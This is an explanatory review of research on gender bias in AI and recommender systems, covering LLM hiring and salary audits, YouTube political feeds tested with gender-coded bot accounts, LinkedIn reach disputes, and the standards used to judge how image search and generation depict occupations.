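| Gao and colleagues | 13, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.1 | Women, in ten models |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | Women |
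| Born and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | Men, in pay advice |

By December 2026, newer models had superseded every GPT, Claude and Gemini model in this table. The results may still describe software in use, because companies often keep cheap older models running and anyone can keep using an open model they have downloaded. But the newest models may behave differently. For example, GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points in callbacks, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap.

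### Occupations, names and unrealistic requests

Occupation explains some of the disagreement. Rozado's models chose women more often in professions with more women, with a correlation of 0.48, which fits the pattern in the *PNAS* study. The overall level differed, however, with Rozado's models favouring women in all 70 professions, although the lead was not significant for carpenters. In Japan, the preference was about as strong for finance managers and doctors as for nurses.

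The audits also conflict over well-paid work. Wang and colleagues found that women's advantage grew with an occupation's wage, whereas most of Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's models gave women the lower-paid jobs. One likely reason is how much information the models had about the applicants. Wang's résumés described education, jobs and skills. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" had no history, so the models could distinguish them only by gender and probably relied on stereotypes about the job.

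The way an audit signals gender affects the size of the gender gap it measures. When Rozado added a line stating each candidate's gender, the share of women chosen rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. In Gerszberg and colleagues' audit, two models' pay gaps were about twice as large when pronouns signalled gender as when first names did. Names are harder to interpret because they also suggest age and social class, so Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used titles instead.

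Removing names led the models to choose men and women equally often in Rozado's experiment and eliminated nearly all of the gap in Hoffstedde's. It may work less well in practice, because only the name differed between the woman and the man in these experiments, while real résumés differ in other ways. Telling the models to ignore gender didn't significantly reduce the gap in Japan.

Small changes to a request can affect the result more than any of this. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama 3.1 to answer as various kinds of person, it chose women for 11% of the advertisements as a disagreeable recruiter and for more than 95% as one who was very open to new experience. Employers are unlikely to give those instructions, but a company that asks a model to act as a "tough, results-driven recruiter" could get a different result from any published audit, and it would have to test its own wording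 to find out.

Gerszberg and colleagues also wonder whether models overcompensate when a request looks like a question about discrimination. Two identical résumés with different names are an unusual input, as is a résumé that states the applicant's race and gender at the top. If overcompensation produces the preference for women, that preference might shrink when a model reads a large pile of ordinary applications. Gaebler's audit is some evidence against this, because it used real applications one at a time and the preference still appeared.

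### Favouring women and stereotyping them at the same time

Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested for both kinds of harm in the same six decision models, which are language models built to return a choice that other software acts on directly. One was commercial (Jev 1.14) and five were open (pplx-decider 27B, clef-flash 9B, granite-switch 8B, Kev 4B and d1 3B). Havinga ran the tests in October 2026, so these models are much newer than most of those in the hiring audits.

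Havinga labelled a test allocative if software could use the answer to decide whether to give someone something. The six models answered yes or no to 70 kinds of decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, a visa or a transplant. Five of them were more likely to say yes to women. The difference was at most 1.5 percentage points, and changing the person from a man to a woman altered between 1% and 3.5% of the final answers.

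The tests labelled representational included questions that the text didn't give enough information to answer. One might describe a woman and a man at a meeting and ask which is the secretary. The right answer is "unknown", which Jev always gave. The five open models sometimes named a person instead, and when they did, they chose the person a stereotype would suggest between 59% and 81% of the time. So at least four of the five favoured women in their decisions but also tended to stereotype people when they guessed.

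Makers of these models advise customers to ignore answers below a certain confidence, but doing so made the stereotyping worse in some models. For granite-switch, it removed 135 of the 347 answers that named someone and raised the stereotyped share from 76% to 85%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-strongest preference for women among the models that scored Japanese résumés, but it had the largest gap in favour of men in the negotiation study. An employer who used it to screen applicants might interview slightly more women. If one of those women asked it how to prepare for the interview, it might suggest a lower salary than it would to a man and advise her to ask about parental leave.

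A single score for "gender bias" would hide biases that run in opposite directions. Suppose a model compares 1,000 pairs of equally qualified women and men, and picks 530 women and 470 men. It advises the men to ask for $150,000 and the women to ask for $5,820 less, the average gap in the negotiation study, and everyone hired gets what they ask for. The women earn about $76.4 million in total and the men $70.5 million, but every woman hired earns less than every man hired, and 60 more men than women are rejected. The biases partly cancel in the totals, but this doesn't help the underpaid women or the rejected men.

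The stereotyped advice adds a harm that doesn't appear in those totals. A woman with no children may object to a model that assumes she wants childcare support, even if she ignores the advice and negotiates the same salary as a man.

Both harms may come from the same associations. A model that links women with being helpful and conscientious might score them higher as employees but also associate them with putting family before pay. Psychologists call this mixture of favourable and limiting beliefs benevolent sexism. If so, Crawford was right to look for a connection between depiction and allocation, but the stereotype would be helping women get hired while lowering their pay. Removing it could then reduce the number of women who get an interview. Researchers could check by weakening these associations in a model and repeating the hiring and salary tests on the same applicants.

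## Whether differently arranged feeds are a harm or a reflection of interests

The hiring audits could keep everything about an applicant the same except gender. That is harder with a feed, because it depends on what its user has already watched, and women and men on average watch different things. NYU Tandon's *What’s in your TikTok feed?* reports that in real viewing histories from the 2024 American election, men were 12.5% more likely to see videos about Donald Trump. Damon McCoy, who co-directs the project that supplied the data, said it was still a big question how much of this came from the algorithm and how much from what people wanted.

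Tan and colleagues tried to separate the two on YouTube by replacing people with automated accounts whose clicks followed a fixed rule.

### The YouTube experiment

The 160 accounts were *gender-coded profiles*, meaning test accounts with viewing habits typical of women or of men but no stated gender. Eighty male-coded accounts watched videos about cars, sports and gaming. Eighty female-coded accounts watched videos from the categories "Howto & Style" and "People & Blogs". The team chose these categories from earlier research on what women and men watch on YouTube. Every account then followed the same procedure:

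1. It watched ten videos that the team had picked, eight from its gendered categories and two from News & Politics, and played more than 80% of each.
2. It took 150 steps through YouTube's homepage recommendations. At each step, the program recorded the videos on offer and clicked on one.
3. It clicked on its gendered categories 80% of the time and on News & Politics 20% of the time.

Each account in both groups therefore clicked on politics about 30 times. If YouTube offered the two groups different political videos, the reason can't be that one group clicked on politics more often.

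The accounts received 509,336 recommendations, of which 78,728 were political. The team based most comparisons on the last 50 steps, when recommendations were more likely to have settled. Political videos made up 17.2% of the female-coded feeds and 13.4% of the male-coded ones (p < 0.01). Accounts within each group also varied widely, with standard deviations of 10.1 and 7.8 points, so the two groups overlapped heavily. Tan and colleagues call the difference relatively modest.

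The videos' subjects differed more. A language model sorted the political videos into 21 issues, and its choices matched those of human coders 89.4% of the time in a sample. The last two columns of the table give a rough count per 100 recommendations of any kind, calculated by multiplying each issue's share by the political share of the feed.

| Issue | Share of political videos, male-coded | Share of political videos, female-coded | Per 100 recommendations, male-coded | Per 100 recommendations, female-coded |
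| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law and crime | 17.8% | 9.4% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Defence | 24.5% | 17.3% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| International affairs | 11.4% | 15.1% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Culture and arts | 4.9% | 8.1% | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Male-coded accounts received more crime videos by both measures. But the gap in defence videos nearly disappears in the last two columns, because female-coded accounts received more political videos overall. The defence gap is about three videos in every thousand.

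The result for crime is also the most secure statistically. Eight of the 21 issues showed a difference at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. If the threshold is divided by 21 to allow for the number of comparisons, only "law and crime" and the environment still pass, while defence, with a p-value of 0.043, does not.

Right-leaning videos made up about 12% of political content for both male-coded and female-coded accounts, so the male-coded accounts were not steered to the right. They received somewhat more left-leaning videos than the female-coded accounts (22.9% against 18.0%, p = 0.07), while the female-coded accounts received more neutral ones (70.9% against 63.3%, p = 0.02).

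### Measuring structure with five accounts

To look for structural bias, Tan and colleagues drew a *co-exposure network* for each group. Each point is an account, and a line joins two accounts if YouTube showed both of them more than 20 of the same political videos in the last 50 steps. Suppose there are only five accounts, and each pair shares this many videos:

| | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
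| A | 34 | 28 | 6 | 3 |
| B | – | 25 | 9 | 4 |
| C | – | – | 22 | 11 |
| D | – | – | – | 31 |

Five of the ten pairs share more than 20 videos, so the network has five lines. With *N* accounts and *E* lines, the density, or share of possible lines, is

*D* = 2*E* ÷ [*N*(*N* − 1)] = 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5

*Modularity* measures how cleanly the network divides into clusters. Here the natural clusters are A, B and C on one side and D and E on the other. Four of the five lines, or 0.8, fall inside a cluster. Some would do so by chance. Each line has two ends, and A, B and C hold seven of the ten ends while D and E hold three, so chance would put 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 of the lines inside clusters. Modularity is the difference, 0.22. (Tan and colleagues also give more weight to lines between accounts that share more videos.)

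If C and D shared 19 videos instead of 22, the line connecting the clusters would disappear, density would fall to 0.4 and modularity would rise to 0.375. Three videos can make that much difference in a tiny network, which is one reason to try several cut-offs, as the team did.

The team also calculated a *clustering coefficient*, which is high when two accounts linked to the same third account tend to be linked to each other. To test each difference between the groups, they shuffled the labels "male-coded" and "female-coded" 1,000 times and checked how often the shuffled labels produced a gap as large as the real one.

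| Measure | Male-coded | Female-coded | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Density | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.635 |
| Modularity | Lower | Higher | 0.076 |

Male-coded accounts were more likely than female-coded accounts to see the same political videos as each other, and this difference in density is the only statistically significant one. They probably overlapped more because the political videos they saw covered fewer subjects. The amount of political content doesn't explain this, since the female-coded accounts saw more of it and so had more chances to overlap. The claim that female-coded accounts split into more distinct clusters rests on the weaker modularity result.

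Neither network can show that YouTube separates women from men, because each contains only one kind of account. In a separate analysis, the team compared the issues YouTube recommended to an account with the issues other accounts had clicked on earlier. Similarity was highest for accounts in the same cluster, 0.052 lower for accounts with the same gender coding in other clusters, and only a further 0.019 lower for accounts with the opposite coding. Some of the first drop results from how the clusters were defined, since each consists of accounts that saw the same videos. Even so, gender coding seems to account for little of the separation. For male-coded accounts alone, the further drop wasn't statistically significant.

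Tan and colleagues also argue that the clusters perpetuate themselves. In their regression, the earlier clicks of an account's cluster predicted its next recommendations as strongly as its own earlier clicks did (both coefficients were 0.36). Collaborative filtering would produce this pattern, but so could software that simply matched videos to each account's favourite subjects, because accounts in one cluster have similar records. The link from recommendations to clicks is less informative, because a program that has to click on a political video can only choose from the ones on its screen.

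### A simulation that assumes a gender weight

To show how such differences could arise, Tan and colleagues simulated users who begin with no systematic difference in political interests. Each user has a list of 21 numbers, one for each issue, which add up to 1 and start out random. The software scores how well users *i* and *j* match:

*S* = cosine similarity of their lists + *β* if they have the same gender label

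Here *β* is a bonus for sharing a label, unrelated to the *β* of the glass-ceiling model. The software then recommends *j*'s content to *i* with a probability proportional to *e*^(*S*/*τ*). When *τ* (tau) is low, it nearly always picks the best matches.

Suppose two candidates have identical lists, but only one shares the user's label, and *β* is 0.05. If *τ* is also 0.05, the software picks the candidate with the same label about 2.7 times (*e*¹) as often as the other. If *τ* is 0.5, it picks that candidate only about 1.1 times (*e*^0.1) as often. A small bonus can therefore have a large effect when there is little randomness in the software's choices.

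The model also makes large interests grow. After each round, each issue's share of the user's interests increases by the product of that share, the issue's share of the recommended content and a learning rate. If a user's interests are 60% crime and 40% culture, and the recommended content has the same mix, a learning rate of 1 raises crime to 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96 and culture to 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56. Scaled back to a total of 1, the mix is 63% crime and 37% culture, even though the recommendations matched the user's original interests.

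Over 150 rounds of the model, the two groups' interests diverge. This shows that a recommender with a slight preference for same-gender matches could separate people who started out alike, but the preference is an assumption. When *β*, the strength of that preference, is zero, the gender labels have no effect and any gap between the groups is due to chance. Tan and colleagues say that the model doesn't identify YouTube's mechanism.

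It also doesn't explain why the male-coded accounts received more crime content, because the rule treats the two labels identically and is just as likely to give more to the female group. A more useful comparison would set *β* to zero and give the groups different viewing habits at the start, as the real accounts had. If the same gap appeared, those habits could explain it without YouTube considering gender at all.

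### Inferred interest or inferred gender

YouTube may have inferred that an account watching cars and football belonged to a man and recommended what men watch, or it may have recommended what other viewers of cars and football watch, without inferring gender. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations of the results, because every male-coded account differed from every female-coded one in what it clicked.

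The groups also differed in a way that had nothing to do with gender. Male-coded accounts had three interest categories and female-coded accounts had two, which affects the team's measure of variety, *Shannon entropy*:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of the feed in each category. The male-coded feeds scored slightly higher, at 2.79 against 2.68. But a set of videos divided evenly among three categories has an entropy of 1.58, compared with 1 for two categories. Interest videos made up 53.0% of the male-coded feeds and 48.1% of the female-coded ones, so an even split would contribute 0.84 to one score and 0.48 to the other. That difference of 0.36 is more than three times the gap the team found. The extra category could easily be the whole reason the male-coded feeds looked more varied.

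A crossed design would be a better test. Researchers could list half of the car-watching accounts as women's and half as men's, and do the same with the accounts that watch style videos. If crime videos appeared mostly on the car-watching accounts, interest would explain the difference, but if they appeared mostly on accounts with one stated gender, gender would explain it.

Some studies have run part of this test by varying the gender signal while keeping behaviour the same. In *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) gave TikTok accounts names such as Michael or Jennifer and had all of them scroll, like, comment and share at the same rates. Across 37,350 videos, the implied gender had no significant effect on how many advertisements an account was shown. This is only modest evidence about feeds in general, because the study used 24 accounts, measured advertisements, and assumed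 that TikTok infers gender from first names.

Job boards respond to a stated gender, but only slightly. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) returned to the audit of four Chinese job boards, which used pairs of profiles identical except for gender. Across all recommendations, the jobs shown to women paid 0.2% less and asked for 0.9% less experience. The earlier version reported a larger pay gap, 1.9%, because it counted only the jobs shown to one profile in a pair and not the other.

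The largest experiment took place on an unnamed short-video platform in Asia with more than 300 million daily users. In *The Effect of Gender-Aware Curation Algorithms on User Engagement in User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned about 383,000 users to see video comments ranked using either their past behaviour alone or both their past behaviour and their gender. Adding gender increased the time spent reading comments by 1.0%. Past behaviour apparently already provided most, but not all, of the information useful for ranking.

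The same change made women 2.6% more likely to comment and men 3.5% less likely. Before the change, women were 25% less likely than men to comment. If 100 men and 75 women commented before, about 96.5 men and 77 women would do so afterwards, narrowing the gap from 25% to about 20%. Nearly two-thirds of the narrowing comes from men commenting less. Someone who wants women to speak up more might welcome this result, even if it might not satisfy people who think everyone should see the same discussion.

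Zhang and colleagues list YouTube among the services that use gender in their recommendations, so the gender weight in the YouTube simulation is at least plausible. They also explain that the Asian platform combines the gender people state with their viewing, so it might record a woman who mostly watches car videos as a man. On such a platform, there is no clear answer to whether feeds reflect people's interests or their gender, because the recorded gender is partly a summary of their interests.

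### What the Douyin studies tested

The evidence about Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, is easy to overstate. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tian and Ge for the claim that Douyin's algorithm preferentially promotes anti-feminist and stereotyped content. Judging by its title, the study is a critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language expresses power. This method can show what posts imply about women, but attributing their popularity to the algorithm would also require comparing what it shows to different accounts, or comparing its feed with what a different ranking would have shown.

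Shi and Li (2024), in *New Digital Divide Shaped by Algorithm?*, used automated accounts on Douyin and varied the price of the phone rather than gender. Accounts on cheap phones received a smaller share of health videos from authenticated sources. The gap narrowed when both groups watched authenticated videos in the same way. If gender works similarly, part of any gap between women's and men's feeds would also disappear once they watched in the same way, and the remaining gap would need investigating.

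Shine's *Douyin's gender-tailored comments sections spark controversy* reports that a user named Liang saw completely different comments under the same video when she switched accounts. One account was new, and she had spent an hour using it to search for and like videos that might appeal to old people. Because the accounts had different histories, Liang's experience shows that Douyin personalises comments, but not that it does so by gender. According to TechNode (2025), Douyin published an explanation in March 2025 that describes a system that predicts users' behaviour.

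Creators can have a different complaint from viewers. If moderators hide a video because it is feminist, its creator loses an audience for a reason unrelated to viewers' interests. *Douyin is taming us* (2026) draws on interviews with 14 feminist creators about visibility and gendered censorship on Douyin. Interviews can document how creators experience censorship and adapt to it, but can't measure how much reach they lose.

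### Who loses from a different feed

It isn't clear that the YouTube results show a harm to women. The female-coded accounts received more political information, which is an advantage if such information is a good. Their political videos also covered a wider range of issues (entropy of 2.11 against 1.91) and were more often neutral. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a straightforward disadvantage for female-coded profiles, but conclude that such bias reinforces inequalities in society.

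Those who see a harm could reply that crime and defence are central to politics, and that people who see less about them have less influence over them. But international affairs is just as central, and female-coded accounts saw more of it. Economic policy was also slightly more common in the political videos those accounts saw (6.0% against 4.6%, not a significant difference). An auditor who wanted to call either group deprived would first have to say which subjects a citizen needs and how much of each.

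Density raises the same problem. A dense network could mean that men share a common stock of news, which helps them talk to each other and organise, or that they are in an echo chamber. The sparser female-coded network could mean independence or isolation. A critic could have called the opposite result a harm to women as well, so density can't identify a harm without evidence about consequences.

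The experiment provides no evidence that feeds influence beliefs or votes, because it used automated accounts, which have neither. Pictures of parliament changed what people believed about how many women sit there, so it's plausible that a feed could change beliefs too. But Tan and colleagues cite experiments on YouTube in which short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects on polarisation, and they don't infer any specific political effect from their own results.

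The case for harm is stronger for people who don't fit the pattern for their gender. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women want to follow defence news. A feed that used only gender might show it to all the men and none of the women, and would be wrong about 50 men and 30 women. A feed that used each person's viewing history could be right about nearly everyone. The 30 women could reasonably complain about the first feed, even though it is right about most women, because it treated them as typical of their gender when it could have used their viewing history.

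One objection to relying on records is that software that learns only from clicks may never offer a woman defence programmes she would have liked. Platforms could check for this by occasionally showing people subjects outside their usual range. If women clicked on the defence videos as often as men did, the earlier difference in feeds would look less like a reflection of their interests. The YouTube experiment couldn't test this, since its accounts clicked by a fixed rule.

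### Switching from "female" to "male" on LinkedIn

On LinkedIn, the possible harm is much clearer but the evidence is weaker. Someone who posts there may be looking for clients or a job, and readers' attention is limited. If LinkedIn showed a post to fewer people because a woman wrote it, she would suffer an allocative harm.

In 2025, the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans asked two men to post identical content at the same time as them. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, but the men's posts had much higher engagement and reach, according to The Independent. Other women then changed the gender on their own profiles. Fortune (2025) reports that Lucy Ferguson, who changed her first name as part of the trend, saw her impressions rise by 818% in 24 hours compared with the previous seven days. Megan Cornish reported a rise of about 400%.

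Most of these tests changed more than gender. Cornish also rewrote her posts and profile in the assertive, "agentic" language that research associates with men, according to Women's Agenda's *Women on LinkedIn see engagement spike after switching profiles to ‘male’*. Gallop and Evans kept the wording the same, but the four people in their test had different followers, and a large following can include many people who rarely open the site.

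Chance can also produce a large rise. Suppose nine of a woman's posts get 1,000 views each and the tenth gets 10,000. If she changes the gender on her profile just before the tenth, she will see a 900% rise that the change did not cause. Davis (2025) explains in *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* that heavy users had been complaining for months about falling reach. People who try something new after a bad spell often see an improvement anyway. Those with dramatic results are also more likely to post about them, though SheThePeople's *Why Are Many Women Changing Their LinkedIn Profiles To Appear Male?* notes that some women saw little change.

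In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), two automated accounts that did the same things at the same time had only about 10% of their feeds in common. That study was about what users see rather than how far their posts travel, but it illustrates why comparing one account with another, or one week with the next, isn't enough. The YouTube experiment had 80 accounts of each kind.

LinkedIn denied the accusation. Sakshi Jain of LinkedIn said its systems don't use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is, according to Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?*. The company said it had tested some of the posts in question and found that gender hadn't affected their distribution. It added that unequal reach in a side-by-side comparison doesn't by itself imply bias.

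Women could get less reach even if LinkedIn's denial is accurate. In The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, Carol Kulik of the University of South Australia said she didn't doubt LinkedIn's assurance that it hadn't designed the algorithm to suppress certain groups. But she said business language is "very male" and thought the algorithm was bound to be sensitive to gendered wording. Another academic in the article suggested that the algorithm might learn from biased users.

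A small bias among readers can grow as a post spreads. For example, a feed might show each post to 100 people and then to ten more for every person who responds. If 12% respond to a post under a man's name, each round reaches 1.2 times as many people as the last. If 11% respond to the same post under a woman's name, each round reaches 1.1 times as many. After ten further rounds, the man's post has about 3,215 views and the woman's about 1,853. The man's post has 74% more views, although the software never used anyone's gender and the response rates differed by only one percentage point.

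LinkedIn is well placed to look for this. Kahn (2020) reported in *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site* that the company began testing every change to the site that year for unequal effects on different groups. Outsiders have much less data. Behzad, Devic and colleagues could audit the tool that recruiters use to find candidates, in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, because they could run searches and collect the rankings, but no outsider can collect every member's feed. The petition *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn* calls for an independent audit of the algorithm.

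LinkedIn could settle much of the dispute with a test that hides authors' names and photographs from a random half of readers and lets each half's responses determine how far a post spreads within that half. If women's posts spread further among readers who couldn't see who wrote them, readers' bias would be the likely cause. If the posts did equally badly in both halves, the company would have to look at how it treats the wording, the subjects or the accounts.

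## Whether systems should depict the world as it is

LinkedIn could check its feed against the standard that the same post should reach as many people under a woman's name as under a man's. People don't agree on a standard for image search. Women made up 87.8% of registered nurses in the United States in 2024, according to Data USA's *Registered nurses*, but that figure doesn't determine what share of the people shown in a search for "nurse" should be women.

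People give three main answers. The pictures could match the real proportions, show women and men in equal numbers, or do whatever best supports the equal standing of women and men in society.

### One page of fifty nurses

Suppose the results page has 50 pictures, each of one nurse.

| Aim | Women | Men | What settles the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the American workforce | 44 | 6 | Employment statistics |
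| Show equal numbers | 25 | 25 | The rule itself |
| Support equal standing | Perhaps 35 | Perhaps 15 | Evidence and argument about what the pictures do |

Matching and equal numbers can be worked out with arithmetic alone. The 35 for equal standing comes from a hypothetical trial in which the search company shows three versions of the page to three large groups of people. The company then shows everyone a photograph of a woman in hospital scrubs, with no clue to her job, and asks what she does.

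| Page | Say the woman is a nurse | Say the page shows the profession fairly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 44 women, 6 men | 40% | 80% |
| 35 women, 15 men | 33% | 75% |
| 25 women, 25 men | 32% | 50% |

A company that wanted patients to stop mistaking women doctors for nurses might choose 35. Going down to 25 would gain only one more point and lose the confidence of a quarter of its users. With different results, the same company could choose 44 or 25.

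Matching pictures of nurses to the workforce depends on the choice of workforce and the number of pictures on screen. Women are 85% of nurses worldwide, according to a World Health Organization report covered by The Week (2025), so a page of 50 pictures would need 42 or 43 women to match the global workforce, rather than 44 to match the American one. A phone may show only eight pictures at a time. If the software picked each picture at random from the American nursing workforce, which is 87.8% women, about 35% of first screens would contain no man (0.878⁸ ≈ 0.35). A chatbot that draws one nurse per request can match the workforce only across many users, by drawing a man about one time in eight.

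Showing equal numbers of women and men could mislead people about who does the work. If pictures of nurses influenced people as strongly as the pictures of parliament did, the page with equal numbers would lower estimates of women's share of nursing by about 10 percentage points compared with the page that matched the actual share. The earlier study of Google results for occupations found a much weaker effect, which would make the difference less than three points.

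Researchers who test image generators don't agree on the standard either. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) had each model draw 50 pictures for each of 30 professions, and counted a significant departure from a one-to-one ratio as bias. A model that drew 44 women and 6 men as nurses would fail that test, yet it would match the actual share of women among American nurses almost exactly. *The Digital Mirror* instead compared pictures with Finnish employment figures, and the generator Ideogram did well by that standard. Women were 98.3% of the people it drew in occupations where women hold over 90% of the jobs, and 7.6% where they hold under 10%, though both results would count as bias under a one-to-one standard.

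For many occupations, it does not yet matter whether image models aim to match the real workforce or to show men and women equally, because their pictures miss both targets in the same direction. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images with four versions of the image model Stable Diffusion. Women are 48% of American scientists, but 82% to 99% of the scientists in the pictures were men. Either target would require more women. Even for nurses, matching the workforce would often mean adding men, since *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) found that all six models it tested drew nurses only as women. The choice of target matters once a model stops exaggerating an occupation's gender imbalance and the real workforce is still unbalanced.

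### Fairness as an accurate reflection

Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?*, defend depicting the world as it is. They call their approach *bias-preserving*, a term from the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her co-authors. They define a search system as fair if its output accurately reflects how gender is distributed and represented in the real world, without introducing, amplifying or reinforcing bias. A *bias-transforming* system would deliberately correct for past inequality. Urchs and colleagues do not use that standard because it requires an ideal world to measure against. Cultures disagree about what such a world would look like, and no dataset describes it.

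A page with 44 women reflects nursing accurately, but it may also reinforce the belief that nursing is women's work. If it does, the page meets one half of the definition and fails the other. A purely bias-preserving standard would require dropping the word "reinforcing" from the definition.

The team applied the definition to German professors of computer science and of social work or social pedagogy. They searched Google for 1,182 women and 200 men by name and institution, and sorted the first 100 results for each person by type, such as university pages, news and research profiles. Men had more links overall. The number of links varied more among women, and more of them had very few, although women's links tended to rank slightly higher in several categories. Women had done a little more to make themselves findable, as 70.2% had a publication list on their university page, compared with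 66.2% of men.

Urchs and colleagues conclude that current systems fall short of their definition, but warn that the algorithms alone may not be responsible. Even the conclusion that the systems fall short is doubtful. The team included every woman teaching these subjects at Germany's universities of applied sciences, which put less emphasis on research, but only samples of everyone else. As a result, 73% of the women taught social work at such institutions, compared with 25% of the men. The published comparison divides the professors only by gender, so the gap in links could come largely from the kind of post they held. In a smaller group of 80, men also listed more publications. A search engine that finds more about people who have published more reflects the world accurately, as the definition requires.

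The audit also tested whether searching academic databases by topic would turn up those 80 professors. The team entered keywords from the professors' university pages into three databases and retrieved 48,541 publications, of which only 44 matched anyone in the group. That is far too few to compare women with men, but the result suggests that a journalist looking for an expert this way would miss nearly all of them.

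### Fraser's test of equal standing

Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, argue that accuracy is the wrong goal. They start from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser's distinction between *redistribution*, which changes who has money, work and other resources, and *recognition*, which changes who counts as an equal. A person can have plenty of money and still lack equal standing, as in Fraser's example of a Black Wall Street banker who can't get a taxi to stop for him. Workers can also lose their income when a company moves its factory abroad to raise profits, even if nobody thinks less of them.

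Fraser combines the two in a test she calls *participatory parity*, under which social arrangements are just when all adults can deal with one another as peers. Each person needs enough material resources to take part, and institutions must have norms that don't systematically devalue some kinds of people. Equal pay would give a woman doctor the resources, but she would still lack parity if patients and colleagues routinely put their medical questions to the man next to her.

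The same test applies to remedies, which must not push anyone else into a lower position. White supremacists may feel that living alongside other races injures their self-esteem, but their claim fails because giving them what they want would subordinate other people. The test also rules out some changes to the page of nurses. If a hospital chain replaced most of the women on the page with men to make nursing look more prestigious, it would endorse the idea that work is worth less when women do it.

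Engelmann and Susser then raise three problems with accuracy. One is that an accurate picture can repeat an injustice. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for doctors returned mostly men and searches for nurses mostly women. These results roughly matched American hospitals at the time, but arguably strengthened the association between women and the lower-paid, lower-status job. Engelmann and Susser see a case for showing a more even mix, but grant that there are reasonable arguments against it.

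Another problem is who decides what counts as accurate. Companies increasingly consult the people their systems depict, but the companies usually choose whom to invite, what to discuss and whether to act on the answers.

Groups are also varied and change over time, so there may be no single accurate picture of them. Suppose 100 women compare two pictures of "a professional woman", one in a suit and one in a welder's mask, and 60 prefer the suit. A model that follows the majority will draw the suit every time. The preference of the other 40 women never appears in the results, and the suit starts to look like a rule about how professional women dress.

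These problems are not equally serious in the case of nurses. Government statisticians count nurses, and few people dispute the count, so uncertainty about the facts is a weak reason for ignoring it. The serious worry is about repeating an injustice. For "a professional woman", no such count exists, and all three problems apply.

Fraser's own writing also makes the argument harder to apply to pictures. In *Rethinking Recognition* (Fraser, 2000), she argues that misrecognition happens when institutions regulate how people deal with each other by norms that rank them, and she rejects the idea that it consists of being "looked down upon" in other people's attitudes or in cultural images. Her examples are marriage laws that exclude same-sex couples, welfare policies that stigmatise single mothers, and racial profiling by the police, whereas a page of pictures of nurses does not regulate anyone.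 Engelmann and Susser could answer that Fraser also counts long-standing informal customs, and that a search engine used in most schools and offices is closer to an institution than a poster is. That seems right for a pattern across millions of searches, but they would then need evidence that the pattern changes how people treat women.

Fraser also worried that campaigns about images could crowd out campaigns about money, a problem she called displacement. The two issues are linked in practice, because norms that devalue "feminine" work help to keep its wages low. But a hospital could fill its website with pictures of male nurses and female surgeons without raising nurses' pay.

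### Which errors women and men find harmful

In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of this kind. They studied software that identifies objects in people's photographs and sometimes reports objects that aren't there. Wrongly reporting an oven in pictures of women *reinforces* a stereotype, reporting one in pictures of men *violates* it, and reporting a bowl in pictures of women is neutral.

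They first asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects people stereotypically associate with women or men. More than half of those asked about an object agreed on a stereotype for only 13 of them, such as handbags and trucks. Nobody reported a stereotype about keyboards, though earlier researchers had treated a model's tendency to link keyboards with men as stereotyping.

The team then randomly assigned 600 people to see a page of search results with one of the three kinds of error. Afterwards the team measured participants' beliefs about women and men, their attitudes, and how they labelled and captioned new pictures, and found no significant differences between the groups.

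A study that asked 300 people how the errors felt gave a different result. Participants rated from 0 to 9 how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed various errors made them feel.

| Errors compared | Women's ratings | Men's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcing against neutral | Reinforcing worse by 0.67 | Reinforcing worse by 0.33 |
| Reinforcing against violating | Reinforcing worse by 0.25 | Violating worse by 0.34 |

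Women objected more when the software wrongly put a skirt on a woman than when it put one on a man, while men did the opposite. In further analysis, much of this difference came from errors about things people wear. Both women and men objected more to errors such as putting lipstick on a man, but men objected more strongly.

A company that only tried to minimise distress would therefore work hardest to avoid wrongly detecting lipstick on men, which would protect the stereotype. Wang and colleagues suggest that men's reaction may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that designers should give it less weight if so. The study didn't test those explanations, and some men may just dislike an error that invites mockery. Fraser's test offers a better reason to weigh the complaints differently. Under that test, what matters is whether an error helps keep someone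 in a lower position, and wrongly detecting a skirt on a man doesn't do much to lower men's standing.

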